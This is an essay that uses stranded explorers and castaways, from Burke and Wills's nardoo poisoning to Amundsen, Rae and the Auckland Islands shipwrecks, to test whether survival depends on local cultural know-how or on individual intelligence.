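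Some of Wills's symptoms fit beriberi well, above all the weakness that began in the legs and affected all three men while they were eating their fill. His appetite fits less well, since beriberi usually takes it away and Wills kept his to the end. His slow pulse could have come from starvation, which slows the heart, or from thiamine deficiency. *Pteridium aquilinum (L.) Kuhn*, a review of the toxicology of bracken, lists a slow heartbeat among the signs in horses that develop the deficiency from eating that fern. The diagnosis is a good one, but it rests largely on the symptoms Wills happened to record while he was dying.

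### Which step the explorers missed

The Yandruwandha ate nardoo regularly, so something about how they prepared or ate it must have protected them. Modern accounts disagree about what it was.

Many say that the explorers failed to roast nardoo. Levy (2016) makes this claim in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, adding that local people roasted the spore cases before grinding them. The BBC lists roasting, grinding with water and exposure to ash, and says that each made the food less toxic. The Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia* also describes roasting, but by people in northwest Victoria, far to the south, who threw away the roasted cases and ground only the spores.

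Closer to the creek, Alfred Howitt, who led the relief party, wrote in *A W Howitt's diary* that women gathered the cases, cleaned off the sand, pounded them between two stones and baked the meal as cakes. He mentions no roasting beforehand, though a passing traveller could easily have missed it. Roasting may also have done little to the enzyme. Cooking destroys most thiaminases, but the one in nardoo can withstand high temperatures, according to *Wernicke's encephalopathy*, a review of thiamine deficiency. The explorers also heated their nardoo, as porridge and probably as bread, and bread baked in a campfire would have picked up ash as well.

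A meal that Wills ate on 3 June is better evidence of what the Yandruwandha did. A man called Pitchery gave him a pile of fish and some nardoo cake, then a large bowl of raw nardoo flour mixed with water into a thin paste. Wills thought his hosts considered the paste a great delicacy. If they ate the flour raw, they were not relying on baking to make it safe, although they could have roasted the cases before grinding them.

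The thin paste fits the view that water was the main safeguard. *Wernicke's encephalopathy* speculates that the explorers did not soak their nardoo for long enough. The blog *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006) says that local people mixed the flour with plenty of water and ate it from a mussel shell rather than a leaf. This could have worked because type I thiaminase needs a cosubstrate. Extra water would dilute both the enzyme and the cosubstrate, and pouring it off would remove some of each. A leaf might add fresh cosubstrate, while a shell would not. But the explorers used water too. Wills ate nardoo porridge on 29 May, and King describes boiling the cases whole when they had nothing to pound them with. If water made the difference, what mattered was how much they used and for how long, which is easy to miss when watching someone else cook.

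Grinding is probably not the missing step, because it opens the hard cases but doesn't remove the enzyme. The Cooper Creek grindstones described in *The Use and Abuse of Aboriginal Ecological Knowledge* (2024) were sandstone slabs about 50 cm long, 30 cm wide and at least 4 cm thick. They were too heavy to carry, so people left them at their seasonal camps near waterholes. The explorers used a pounding stone they found at an empty camp, but Wills complained that the nardoo left his body looking much as it had when he ate it. They may have ground it too coarsely or left in the cases, which people in northwest Victoria threw away.

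It is also possible that no single step made nardoo safe. Friends of the ANBG's *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* says that local processing only partly neutralised the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha got their vitamins from a varied diet. The meals they gave Wills included several kinds of fish and two fat rats baked in their skins. By 20 June the explorers were eating nothing but nardoo. This explanation has the advantage of not depending on an unrecorded recipe. Its main difficulty is that the men were already very weak on 7 June, after several days of plentiful fish. They may have been too depleted to recover so quickly, or their badly prepared nardoo may have destroyed the thiamine in the fish.

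Burke and Wills more likely died because they tried to live on nardoo, a single food from the local diet, than because they forgot to roast it. The roasting explanation is common, but the evidence does not justify it. They still lacked local know-how, though copying the whole diet would have been much harder than copying a single recipe.

### Why the mistake was hard to detect

Some foods that contain thiaminase cause symptoms quickly. In western Nigeria, people who eat a certain caterpillar can feel sick and dizzy within hours, according to *Thiamine Deficiency in Tropical Pediatrics*. The explorers had no such warning with nardoo, which filled them up, and they were already weak when they started eating it. Badly prepared cassava can also harm people slowly after a meal that seemed good.

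Wills suspected the nardoo was making him ill. On 15 June he cut down on it, and five days later he wrote that it would not agree with him "in any form", which suggests he had tried preparing it differently. But he also had reason to doubt his suspicion, because King seemed to be doing well on the same food and the Yandruwandha were obviously healthy. Wills could also blame the cold, his constipation and the lack of fat and sugar in his diet. In his last days he even thought the nardoo was starting to agree with him.

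A cleverer man than Wills would have faced the same misleading signs, and doctors could not have told him what to look for. *A fresh look at thiamine deficiency* describes how surgeons in the Dutch East Indies linked beriberi to diet during the nineteenth century, while the underlying cause remained obscure. The Yandruwandha did not know about thiamine either, but they had safe ways of eating nardoo and did not need to know why those methods worked. Wills had to work out what was wrong and how to correct it in a few weeks, while getting weaker. Even if he had been certain that the nardoo was harming him, he could not have stopped eating it without finding other food.

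### Other causes

Poor leadership explains much of why the men were stranded. Favenc thought that an experienced leader with Burke's resources would have found the journey easy, and Australian Book Review's *Three pale strangers* contrasts Burke with the capable explorers John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory. Burke split his party and took too little food to the Gulf. The timing of Brahe's departure was bad luck, but Brahe and Wright would still have found Burke if he had stayed at the depot.

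These mistakes explain why three weak men had to live off Cooper Creek, but the argument from lost explorers is about why they failed to. The mistakes also left the men in poor condition from the start, so their failure is weak evidence of what healthy newcomers could manage. "Poor leadership" also overlaps with missing know-how, since Stuart and Gregory were good at bushcraft, a practical skill that people learn from experience and from one another.

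Scurvy is a possible but unlikely cause. Portulac contains vitamin C, and although boiling destroys some of it, the men ate as much as they liked for a month. Wills gathered more at the end of May. His diary for May and June describes his bowels and legs in detail but never mentions bleeding gums. However, King told the inquiry that he and Gray had severe pains in the legs and back on the return from the Gulf, well before they ate any nardoo. Hard walking or the early stages of some deficiency could have caused these pains. A month on so little flour and dried meat would not have supplied much thiamine, so nardoo may have worsened a deficiency that began on the march.

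General starvation is harder to rule out. Wills told his father that they were starving less from an "absolute want of food" than from the food's lack of nourishment. If much of the nardoo passed through them undigested, two kilograms a day would have fed them far less than the weight suggests. Wasting and thiamine deficiency can occur together, and the diary does not have enough detail to distinguish them.

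The explorers need not have depended so heavily on nardoo. On 10 May, Wills boiled some beans that the Yandruwandha called *padlu*. He compared them to chestnuts and noted that they grew nearly everywhere, but his diary for the following weeks does not mention eating them again. The creek also had plenty of fish. In late September, two of Howitt's men, who were newcomers too, caught 72 lb between three o'clock and sunset at a waterhole near the old depot. Howitt's diary mentions fishing with hooks, and Wills had given hooks away in May.

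The catch supports one premise of the argument, that the place could feed people, but it weakens the claim that the explorers needed local know-how to survive there. Henrich and McElreath list making a fishing net among the things the explorers did not know how to do, but Howitt's men seem to have caught their fish without one. His party was healthy and well supplied, and the fish may have been easier to catch in warmer weather, so Burke's men might not have caught as many. Still, ordinary European fishing tackle could have done much to keep them alive.

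### Burke and the Yandruwandha

Burke is also notorious for driving away the people who were feeding him. King's account is the main source for this episode, which happened while Wills was visiting the depot in late May and early June. Some Yandruwandha men came to fish nearby and shared their catch over several days. When one of them took an oilcloth from the explorers' hut, Burke fired his revolver over the man's head. Others invited King to come and eat, but he refused because he was afraid they would take the stores. When one of them threatened him with a boomerang, King fired over their heads as well.

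That night a large group returned, painted and carrying nets of cooked fish. King thought they wanted to surround Burke. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to fire. The two men then gathered up five of the nets and lived on the fish. King explained that Burke was afraid of being too friendly "lest they should be always at our camp". King's account doesn't include the visitors' side, but they brought cooked food after a quarrel and may well have been trying to make peace.

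Levy says the explorers rejected help because they saw the Yandruwandha as inferiors. There was certainly contempt in the party. In May, Wills wrote with heavy sarcasm about the pleasant prospect of "living like the blacks". But he also ate and slept at their camps several times that month, and on 4 June he went to stay with them to see whether he could live as they did and what he could learn. Burke had also gone looking for them in May to find out about nardoo. King says that when they met, the explorers could not explain that they wanted to be shown how to find it. Favenc says the Yandruwandha refused to show them. King's explanation deserves more weight because he was there and Favenc was not.

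Burke's shots may have mattered less than most retellings suggest. The dates in the diary suggest that the Yandruwandha hosted Wills for two days after the shooting, then made signs that he should leave and moved camp. They did the same to King a month later, after feeding him for four days, although he had come to them alone and in need. Three hungry men who contributed little were a burden to feed, and Favenc suggests that the Yandruwandha moved repeatedly to avoid it.

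Burke's conduct showed some failure of intelligence, of attitude and of know-how. He had some reason to fear losing his stores, but they were nearly gone, and he could have worked out that regular meals were worth more than an oilcloth. He also did not know what his hosts on Cooper Creek expected in return for the fish, or how to settle a dispute with them. Local people learned such things in childhood, as they learned to prepare nardoo.

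Turning away teachers left the men to rely on their own reasoning, which failed to keep them alive, so their case still partly tests the argument from lost explorers. But the refusal changes the lesson, because the know-how they needed was in use a few miles away, and a more tactful leader might have had time to learn some of it. McKenzie, in *Burke and Wills*, calls their failure to use Indigenous expertise a key mistake.

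### King's survival

After Burke died, King went on up the creek alone. He found a bag with two weeks' worth of nardoo in an empty camp, and shot some crows. He went back and buried Wills, then followed footprints in the sand until he found the Yandruwandha. They fed him and gave him a place to sleep. They asked about his companions by covering a finger with sand and pointing to where Wills lay. When he showed them in the same way that Burke was dead too, they seemed very sorry for him.

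When the Yandruwandha tried to send King away after four days, he pretended not to understand and followed them to their next camp. There he shot crows for them, and they built him a windbreak. A woman who had given him nardoo showed him a sore on her arm. He washed it and treated it with silver nitrate, and from then on she and her husband fed him every morning and evening. The group came to treat him as one of themselves. When he took them to Burke's body, they wept and covered it with branches. King had lived with them for about two months when Howitt's party found him on 15 September.

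The Dig Tree's *Living with Indigenous People* reports an Aboriginal view that King did women's work, because people had seen him unload the camels and set up the campfires. Women also gathered and ground the nardoo, but most of the hosts Wills names in his diary are men. If the explorers dealt mainly with men, they may have been asking the wrong people how to prepare nardoo, although no source confirms this.

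King makes a useful comparison because he lived on the same creek and ate the same plant. He was failing when he gathered and cooked for himself, but survived when he depended on the Yandruwandha. So neither the place nor nardoo was enough to kill a man who ate as the Yandruwandha did. It is unclear which part of their help saved him. Besides well-prepared nardoo, he had fish, shelter and company, and he no longer had to gather and grind food for three people. He may also have been tougher than the others. On 20 June, before this help, Wills noted that King was holding out "by far the best".

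King did not recover fully. Howitt found him "wasted to a shadow" and hard to follow when he spoke. He looked much better the next day, but he was still tired and weak two weeks later, and *dispatches from fern frontier* says that the nerves in both his legs never recovered. The lasting nerve damage fits beriberi. The rapid improvement might also fit, since thiamine can relieve severe deficiency within days, but a starving man would also look better after a good meal.

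In his narrative, King does not mention learning to make nardoo safe. The Yandruwandha gave him food they had already prepared, and he went along on their fishing trips. He stayed alive by making himself welcome, and he worked out how to do this in a few days with a gun, some silver nitrate and a few signs. When Howitt gave out presents on 24 September, the Yandruwandha called the flour "white-fellow nardoo" and explained that they understood the gifts were for feeding King.

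## Travellers who learned from local people

If Franklin's men and Burke's party died because they lacked local know-how, equally intelligent outsiders who learn it should survive in the same kinds of places. Boyd and colleagues give the example of the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on King William Island from 1903. They credit the Netsilik with teaching him to sew furs, catch seals and drive dogs. All seven men in his party survived both winters there, and their ship became the first to sail the whole Northwest Passage.

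Boyd and colleagues also say that stranded explorers who survive often do so because of local hospitality. Hospitality is weaker evidence for the argument than learning is, because a guest can live on what his hosts catch without learning any of their skills, as John King did at Cooper Creek. The strength of each survivor's case as evidence therefore depends on what local people provided.

### Amundsen's first autumn

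Amundsen wanted to sail the Northwest Passage and to find out where the north magnetic pole now lay. He had six companions and a 47-ton former herring boat, the *Gjøa*. Amundsen writes in *The North West Passage* (1908) that they carried enough food and equipment for five years. In September 1903 they moored at Uqsuqtuuq, now Gjoa Haven, because compass readings there put them about 90 nautical miles from the magnetic pole, the distance he wanted for his observations.

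The crew fed themselves well before they met any local people. Amundsen knew from earlier reports that herds of caribou, which he calls reindeer, gathered each autumn near an islet in the strait to the south. He sent two men there by boat, and they returned on 26 September with twenty carcasses. In October herds of up to several hundred passed the harbour on their way to the mainland, and one man shot thirteen animals in a day. When five Inuit first visited the ship in late October, about a hundred carcasses lay on deck. The crew had done this without any Netsilik teaching, but they had modern rifles, and both of the men sent south had worked for years in the Arctic Sea.

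The crew did less well with skins. They had brought outer clothing of reindeer fur from home, but Amundsen and his second-in-command, Godfred Hansen, wanted soft underclothes and tried to dress the calves' hides themselves. They did not know whether to dry the hides slowly or over a quick fire, so they hung them from the cabin roof and felt them every day. The Inuit laughed at the results. Amundsen thought they would eventually have "botched up" something wearable, but he bought dressed skins from the Inuit instead, for one sewing needle each.

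The crew also built with snow that autumn. For one observatory they sawed blocks weighing about a hundred kilograms, stacked them into straight walls and stretched thin cloth over the top, so they didn't have to build a vault, the difficult part of a snow house. They built another observatory in the Inuit style, and Amundsen admitted it was no work of art. During the winter an older man named Teraiu gave them lessons. They had to learn more than how to cut and stack blocks. In *Roald Amundsen on the Inhabitants of the North Magnetic Pole* (1908), an extract from his book, Amundsen explains that the Netsilik first looked for a site sheltered from the wind and close to water, and judged whether the snow was fit to use.

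Learning to travel took longer. On 1 March 1904, about four months after the first visit, Amundsen set out by sledge for the magnetic pole but turned back within days because of the cold. He left again in April and stayed out for about seven weeks. Although he had already sailed on a sealer, spent a winter in the Antarctic and studied earlier explorers' accounts, he needed roughly five months of contact before he could make a long winter journey.

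The dogs give a better idea of what the men might have suffered without their stores. By Christmas seven of the best had died of a disease that had also struck on the voyage out. Amundsen concluded, too late, that they probably lacked fat, because they had eaten only lean caribou all winter. On the voyage they had lived on dried cod, which is also lean, so his explanation is plausible, though nobody tested it. The Netsilik got their winter fat from seals. Amundsen's men had other food on board, but a crew with only that autumn's caribou might have slowly starved despite having plenty of meat.

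### Ross, Rae and Schwatka

Seventy years before Amundsen, the Scottish naval officer John Ross also looked for the Northwest Passage. In 1829 his ship, the *Victory*, became trapped off the Boothia Peninsula, east of King William Island. He and 19 of his 22 crew survived four Arctic winters. Netsilik families camped near the ship in the first winter. They sold the crew food and fur clothing, drew maps of the coast and guided Ross's nephew, James Clark Ross, on sledge journeys.

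In 1832 Ross abandoned the ship and led his men north to Fury Beach, where an earlier naval expedition had left a large store of food after losing a ship. They built a hut and spent the fourth winter there, with no Inuit nearby to help. A whaler picked them up the next summer. Three of the 23 men died in a little over four years, or about 3 per cent a year, which is close to the rate on the worst of the six naval expeditions that Park and Stenton compared with Franklin's. Ross's case therefore shows that a small crew could last four winters on European stores with useful but irregular help from the Netsilik, but it does not show that local know-how kept them alive.

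John Rae, who later brought home the first Inuit reports of Franklin's fate, relied much less on carried supplies. In about ten years as a surgeon at a Hudson's Bay Company post, he had learned to hunt and travel on snowshoes from Cree and other experienced hunters. In 1846 he took twelve people, including the Inuit interpreter Ouligbuck and his son, to Repulse Bay, northwest of Hudson Bay, with far less food than a winter there required. They shot caribou and netted fish in the autumn, and all survived.

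Rae spent that winter in a miserably cold stone house. He learned from Inuit how to build snow houses, and when he returned to Repulse Bay with seven others in 1853, they wintered in snow houses and found them more comfortable. They had killed more than a hundred caribou by the end of September, and again nobody died. The two winters make an unusually direct comparison, because the same leader lived in the same place before and after he adopted a local technique. But Rae had already kept his men alive without snow houses, so the comparison shows that the technique improved comfort and saved fuel, not that it saved lives.

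Frederick Schwatka, a United States Army lieutenant, led the longest of these sledge journeys. He set out from Hudson Bay in April 1879 to look for records of the Franklin expedition, and returned in March 1880 after travelling 5,232 km. His party consisted of four newcomers and fourteen Inuit, including women and children. Ebierbing, an Inuk who had worked with Hall, was the guide and interpreter. They started with about a month's provisions and lived mainly on caribou, of which they killed 522.

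In the summer of 1879, Schwatka travelled along the northwest coast of King William Island, where Franklin's men had come ashore. No one starved, so a few healthy people with a good hunter could live on that coast for part of the year. Tuluak, one of the Inuit, usually did the hunting. Schwatka and his three companions ate Inuit food, wore Inuit clothes and slept in snow houses, but they always had experts with them, so the journey is little evidence of whether the four could have managed alone.

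### Cabeza de Vaca on the Gulf coast

Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, a Spanish officer, was one of about 300 men whom Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528. They lost contact with their ships, built boats and tried to follow the coast to Mexico. Storms scattered them, and about eighty landed on or near an island off Texas that November. Only about fifteen were still alive by spring. Eight years after the landing in Florida, Cabeza de Vaca and three others, Andrés Dorantes, Alonso del Castillo and an enslaved African named Estevanico, met Spaniards in northwest Mexico. They were the only members of the inland party known to have come back.

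Cabeza de Vaca's account is the main source for those years. Local people took in the castaways and fed them, but they had little to spare, and illness soon killed many of them as well. They later made Cabeza de Vaca work, and he dug edible roots from under the water until his fingers bled. He eventually became a trader, carrying shells inland from the coast and returning with hides, flint and red ochre. Groups that were often at war with one another let him pass and fed him because they wanted the goods. In the last part of the journey, the four men worked as healers, and the people they met gave them food and escorted them to the next settlement.

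He learned several languages and acquired local know-how, such as where people went for prickly pears and other seasonal foods. But most of the eighty who came ashore in Texas died within months, although they had met local people almost immediately. Their hosts could not easily feed so many newcomers in winter, and the newcomers could not learn enough before they starved. His survival and his companions' deaths show that local people could keep alive a few outsiders who became useful to them, but might be able to do little for a large group.

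### Who was taught and who was fed

The table sets these parties beside Franklin's.

| Party | People | Deaths | Duration | Main food | Part played by local people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, 1845–48 | 129 | 129 | Probably under 3½ years | Ship's stores | Few meetings; sold a small seal |
| Ross, 1829–33 | 23 | 3 | Four winters | Stores, with some fish and game | Sold food and clothes, guided, drew maps |
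| Rae, 1846–47 | 13 | 0 | One winter | Caribou and fish | Interpreted and taught |
| Rae, 1853–54 | 8 | 0 | One winter | Caribou and fish | Interpreted; earlier teaching still in use |
| Schwatka, 1879–80 | 18, of whom 4 newcomers | 0 | 11 months | Caribou | Guided, hunted, made clothes and shelter |
| Amundsen, 1903–05 | 7 | 0 on the island | 23 months | Stores and caribou | Sold skins, taught building and travel |
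| Cabeza de Vaca, 1528–36 | About 300 marched inland | All but 4 died or disappeared | 8 years | Roots, shellfish, fruit, gifts | Fed, put to work, traded, escorted |

In his preface, Amundsen mentions the lonely grave of Gustav Wiik, who took the magnetic readings on King William Island. Wiik fell ill and died in March 1906, during a third winter far to the west of the island.

Only Rae comes close to passing the argument's test. He went into harsh country with little food, used skills he had learned from people who lived in such places, and kept everyone alive, but he had guns, nets and two Inuit companions during his first winter. Amundsen also learned real skills, but he had enough stores to survive without them. Ross bought what he needed or found it in a naval depot. Schwatka travelled with the people who had the skills, and Cabeza de Vaca lived for long periods on food others gave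 him.

If a newcomer survives after a few months of lessons, ordinary intelligence is enough to use local know-how once someone passes it on. A newcomer who survives because his hosts feed him shows that their know-how is valuable, but he may have none of it himself. Boyd and colleagues need the first kind of case to show that the explorers lacked only information, but most of the survivors are closer to the second kind or are mixtures of the two.

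Meeting experts is also not enough to learn their skills. Franklin's expedition included at least two men who had spent winters near Inuit. Francis Crozier, who led the final march, had been a midshipman on a naval expedition that wintered close to Inuit camps between 1821 and 1823. Thomas Blanky, the ice master of the *Terror*, had spent four winters in the Arctic under Ross. Both must have seen people who lived on seals, but as far as anyone knows, neither could hunt seals through the ice well enough to feed a crew. Earlier expeditions had bought seal meat when they wanted it, so their sailors had little reason to spend months learning to hunt seals.

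### How much of the contrast with Franklin survives

Amundsen's and Franklin's expeditions both spent two winters near the same island, but they differed in several ways besides how much they learned from local people, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment.

The most obvious difference is party size. Amundsen had seven men to feed, while Crozier led 105 ashore. The hundred carcasses on the *Gjøa*'s deck came to about fourteen per man, but Crozier's party would have had less than one each. At the rate Schwatka's party used caribou, 105 people would have needed about 3,000 in eleven months, though his dogs ate a good part of the meat and Crozier's men had no dogs to feed.

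The place and the season also differed. The *Gjøa* lay about fifty yards from shore, while Franklin's ships were stuck in the pack ice off a coast with little game. Amundsen arrived in time for the autumn caribou migration and thought he had been lucky with it. Open water at their usual crossing seems to have sent the caribou along the shore past his harbour. According to him, they left the island for the winter, so Crozier's men, who landed in April, came at a bad time even for good hunters. Amundsen's men were also healthy when they began learning.

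Amundsen also drew on what he knew about Franklin's expedition. The charts Franklin carried did not make clear whether water separated King William Land from Boothia, and he took his ships down the exposed western side. Rae's journey of 1854 helped to show that King William Land was an island with a passage to the east, and Amundsen went that way. He also knew from the history of the search for Franklin that a large party could not count on feeding itself there. He had read earlier explorers so closely that he greeted his first Netsilik visitors with a word he had found in books by Ross and by Heinrich Klutschak, one of Schwatka's companions. When they answered, he recognised the reply from McClintock's writings.

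The successful cases are not independent, because Amundsen drew on Ross, Rae and Schwatka's party as well as on the Netsilik. He could avoid Franklin's route because others had spent years finding out where it led. This is good evidence for cumulative culture, since no single traveller could have gathered all that information. But much of it was geographical knowledge gathered by Europeans, which Franklin could not have obtained merely by learning how local people hunted seals.

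The survival of Amundsen's crew proves little by itself. At the average death rate of the six naval expeditions that wintered in harbours, 1.67 per cent a year, a party of seven has about a four in five chance of getting through two years without a death. The crew's survival is consistent with Boyd and colleagues' argument, but it would also be the likely result if the Netsilik had taught them nothing.

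The remaining contrast is narrower and mostly concerns travel. British crews could live through a winter beside a ship full of food, but Inuit clothing, snow houses and sledging methods let small parties leave the ship, or do without one, and come back. Rae used these skills with very little food from home, and Schwatka covered more than 5,000 km with people who had grown up with them. Franklin's men needed these skills once they left their ships, and did not have them. But the parties that survived were small and mostly healthy, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 105 men such skills would have saved. They might have helped a few of the fitter men reach the mainland, but it is hard to see how they could have saved the whole party in April 1848.

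### Choosing a teacher

These successes partly support Pinker's side of the dispute, because the travellers' decisions did not require generations of inherited knowledge about the place. Those who did well had to notice that someone else's method was better and find a way to benefit from it. Amundsen saw within days that he should buy skins instead of dressing them himself, and he spent the first meetings learning his visitors' words for things. Rae compared a stone house with a snow house and came to prefer the snow house. Cabeza de Vaca worked out that hostile groups would protect a man who brought them goods.

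Intelligence helped these travellers find and use know-how, but the know-how itself came from local people. Amundsen could tell that his hides were bad long before he could have discovered how to make good ones. This fits the theory of Boyd and colleagues, which gives an important role to people who can judge whom to copy. The cases do count against the stronger claim that human success is "not due to our intelligence", because a traveller who chose badly or learned slowly would have got much less from the same teachers.

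Explorers also did not always adopt the methods they recognised as good. Ross saw the Netsilik thriving on oil and fat meat and concluded that this diet was the secret of living in the Arctic. He wished European sailors could acquire a taste for it, but his men still relied heavily on ordinary ship's food while it lasted.

Learning local skills takes time, and travellers need food while they learn. Amundsen could survive a failed sledge journey after four months because he had years of food on the ship. Rae had learned much of what he needed at a trading post, where a bad day's hunting did not mean starvation. The sailors who came ashore with Crozier had no comparable reserve.

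## Groups with no one to teach them, and how the cases were chosen

Unlike Amundsen and Rae, the United States Navy lieutenant Isaac Strain found no one willing to teach him. In January 1854 he led a party of 27 into the forests of the Isthmus of Darien, in what is now Panama, to look for a canal route. Henrich uses the expedition as a lost-explorer case alongside the more familiar ones of Franklin and of Burke and Wills. It interests him partly because it took place in the tropics. Humans and their ancestors foraged for roughly two million years before farming, so Henrich reasons that if people are evolved for anything, it should be for foraging in a warm climate.

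### Strain in the Darien

In Henrich's account, Strain ignored the advice of the local Cuna, and his men soon ran short of food. They could not fish after their fishhook broke, and they failed to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most stayed alive on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six men died before a British survey party with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

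*Strain's Zug durch den Isthmus von Darien*, a German account from the 1850s based partly on Strain's official report, differs on several points. Strain tried to hire a guide and offered a third of the expedition's budget, but nobody would go. Some Indians joined him on the second day, then handed the party over to five others, who led it into the forest and disappeared. Five of Strain's men had already lost touch with the main group, so 22 made the long march. Seven of them died, three after rescuers had found them. Strain walked and rafted out with three companions and organised the rescue, using a boat from a British warship and canoes from the town of Yavisa. The canoemen twice refused to go on because they feared the Indians, so they were probably not Cuna themselves.

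The party carried food for only ten days because earlier surveyors had described an easy crossing. One of them had put the highest point at 150 feet, but Strain found mountains of 1,000 to 3,500 feet. Bad maps therefore explain how the men became stranded, much as bad decisions explain what happened to Franklin and Burke. Poor leadership is a less likely cause here. Ormsby, in *The Darkest Jungle*, a review of Todd Balf's book about the expedition, credits Strain with preventing a much worse disaster. His officers took the same rations as the men, and everyone had an equal vote on important decisions.

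Much of what went wrong after the food ran out does look like a lack of know-how. The men built rafts from wood so heavy that it barely floated, although the Cuna made large dugout canoes in the same region. They ate a seed that made them vomit for days, and the officer left in charge of the main group fell violently ill after trying some unknown berries. They had little chance to learn from the Cuna, who left their villages as the party approached. Ormsby reports that the owners at one village had wrecked seven canoes so that the strangers could not use them.

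It is less clear that anyone could have lived by foraging along that river in the dry season. The men ate best during the five days when they found plantains and bananas in abandoned plantations. The local people evidently farmed, so their success does not show that the forest could feed 22 foragers. Henrich adds that monkeys do well there, but some monkeys can live on leaves that people cannot digest. In *Surviving a tortuous expedition*, another review of Balf's book, Prince (2004) notes that the small game and birds were hard to catch. Strain's weight fell from 145 pounds to 75 during the march.

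### Two wrecks on one island

Castaways on uninhabited islands are a different kind of test, because they had no local people to feed them, teach them or drive them off. If outsiders die for lack of local know-how, these groups should have died too.

The Auckland Islands lie 465 km south of New Zealand. A British colony there had lasted less than three years, and nobody lived on the islands in 1864. On 3 January the schooner *Grafton* dragged her anchor in a gale and struck the southern coast. According to The Generalist Academy's *Twin shipwrecks* (2021), her crew of five saved a gun, a dinghy, some food, four tools, wood and canvas. On 11 May the *Invercauld*, a much larger ship, hit the northern end of the same island, but neither crew ever learned of the other. Nineteen of the *Invercauld*'s 25 men reached shore, according to Explorersweb's *Two Groups of Castaways Marooned on the Same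 Island*. They had a little food, some wood from the wreck and two boxes of matches.

All five of the *Grafton*'s men survived. Captain Thomas Musgrave and François Raynal, the French mate, led them in building a stone hut, for which they made their own cement. The NZ Herald describes a small democratic government, with shared prayers and Bible readings. By Raynal's account, they also tanned sealskins for boots and built a forge with sealskin bellows to make fittings for enlarging their dinghy. After 19 months, three of them sailed it to Stewart Island, at the southern tip of New Zealand. The Department of Conservation, which looks after the wreck site, says that the voyage took five days and that a ship then went back for the other two.

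After the wreck, the *Invercauld*'s men split up, and some of them turned to violence and cannibalism. Only three were still alive when a passing ship found them about a year later. The historian Druett (2019), in *shipwrecks and castaways memoirs*, blames much of the death toll on the "lassitude and poor leadership" of Captain George Dalgarno. She thinks Robert Holding, an ordinary seaman, did the most to keep the men alive.

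New Zealand Geographic's *A tale of two shipwrecks* raises the question of whether luck or leadership explains the difference. Leadership probably mattered, but the comparison cannot show how much. The *Grafton*'s men had a gun, tools and a boat. They came ashore in midsummer and had four months to build a hut and learn where the seals were before winter, when animals became scarce. The other crew landed just as winter began, with almost nothing and nearly four times as many people to feed. The evidence about leadership also comes from witnesses with a stake in the story. Dalgarno's short report left out most of the details, Holding typed his memoir in old age, and the sixteen men who died on the island could not give their side.

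A third wreck makes it harder to explain the contrast by character alone. In 1866 the *General Grant* sank off the same islands, and 15 of the 83 people aboard got ashore. Four of them disappeared trying to sail to New Zealand and one died of illness, but the other ten survived for 18 months until a ship rescued them. Across the three wrecks, 18 of the 39 people who reached land survived. None of the three groups had local teachers, yet survival ranged from 3 of 19 to 5 of 5, so something else must have caused the differences.

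### Four hunters on Edgeøya

Four Russian hunters lasted far longer in a harsher place. In 1743, ice trapped their walrus-hunting ship off Edgeøya, an uninhabited island in eastern Svalbard. The ship had come from Mezen, near the White Sea, and the four went ashore to look for a hut that men from the town had built on the island. They found it and spent the night there, but in the morning the ship had gone. They had a musket with twelve charges, an axe, a knife, a kettle and about twenty pounds of flour.

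Pierre Louis Le Roy, a scholar in St Petersburg, interviewed two of the survivors and published their story in the 1760s. According to him, the men killed twelve reindeer with their twelve shots. They then hammered iron found in driftwood into spearheads, killed a polar bear with the spears, and used its sinews to string a bow made from a tree root. They killed about 250 reindeer with the bow over six years. A Russian ship picked up three of the men in 1749. The fourth had died, apparently of scurvy.

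| Group | Reached shore | Survived | Time stranded | What they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grafton*, 1864 | 5 | 5 | 19 months or more | Gun, dinghy, food, four tools, wood, canvas |
| *Invercauld*, 1864 | 19 | 3 | About a year | A little food, wood, matches |
| *General Grant*, 1866 | 15 | 10 | 18 months | Two boats and a little food |
| Edgeøya, 1743 | 4 | 3 | 6 years | Musket, axe, knife, kettle, flour, a hut |

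### Improvisation and skills from home

Boyd and colleagues could reply that these survivors did not rely on intelligence alone either. The *Grafton* had sailed from Sydney partly to look for seals, so its crew already planned to hunt the animals that later fed them. Raynal had spent six years at sea and eleven on the Australian goldfields, according to Afloat's *auckland island shipwrecks*. People on the goldfields often had to build and mend things for themselves. Cement-making, tanning and forging are old crafts that nobody on the island had to invent, though Raynal had to work out how to practise them with shells, sealskin and scrap from a wreck.

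The hunters on Edgeøya brought even more suitable know-how. They came from a community that hunted in Svalbard, and one of them had spent several winters on its western side. Le Roy credits this man with the group's precautions against scurvy, which included eating raw frozen meat and scurvy grass and drinking fresh reindeer blood. The man who died had disliked the blood. One death in a second-hand story is weak evidence for any particular remedy, but the advice clearly came from experience, not reasoning on the spot. The hut also came from earlier hunters.

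The bow is harder to credit to inheritance. The men knew what a bow was, as almost everyone does, but they had to work out how to make one on an island without trees. They needed a usable root, iron for the arrowheads, and a bear for the string, and to kill the bear they first had to make spears. Pinker's account of the cognitive niche predicts this kind of planning. But the plan also depended on ideas the hunters had inherited, such as the bow itself and the working of hot iron.

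These castaways all combined general skills from home with improvisation. Nobody lived on the Auckland Islands, so the *Grafton*'s men could not have learned their skills from locals. Their survival counts against a rule that newcomers need know-how developed in the place itself. It is compatible with the broader cultural niche hypothesis, since the crafts they used had built up over many generations elsewhere.

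The places also differ in how much know-how they require. Seals under winter ice are far harder to kill than seals on an island beach, which a man can kill with a club. Even so, NBR, a New Zealand business publication, reports that the *Grafton*'s crew all had boils and other ailments from intermittent semi-starvation and a diet of sea lion. They survived long enough to leave, whereas the Netsilik raised families on King William Island, where five men with one gun might have done much worse.

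### Why the Polar Inuit could not remake their kayaks

Critics of the explorer cases can nearly always blame the explorers. Burke fired at people who were feeding him, and Franklin let his ships freeze in far from shore. This objection does not apply to the Polar Inuit, whose lost tools Boyd and colleagues also cite. They had grown up in the region, had no prejudice against Inuit methods, had not been ordered there, and did not have to master the skills before a ship's stores ran out.

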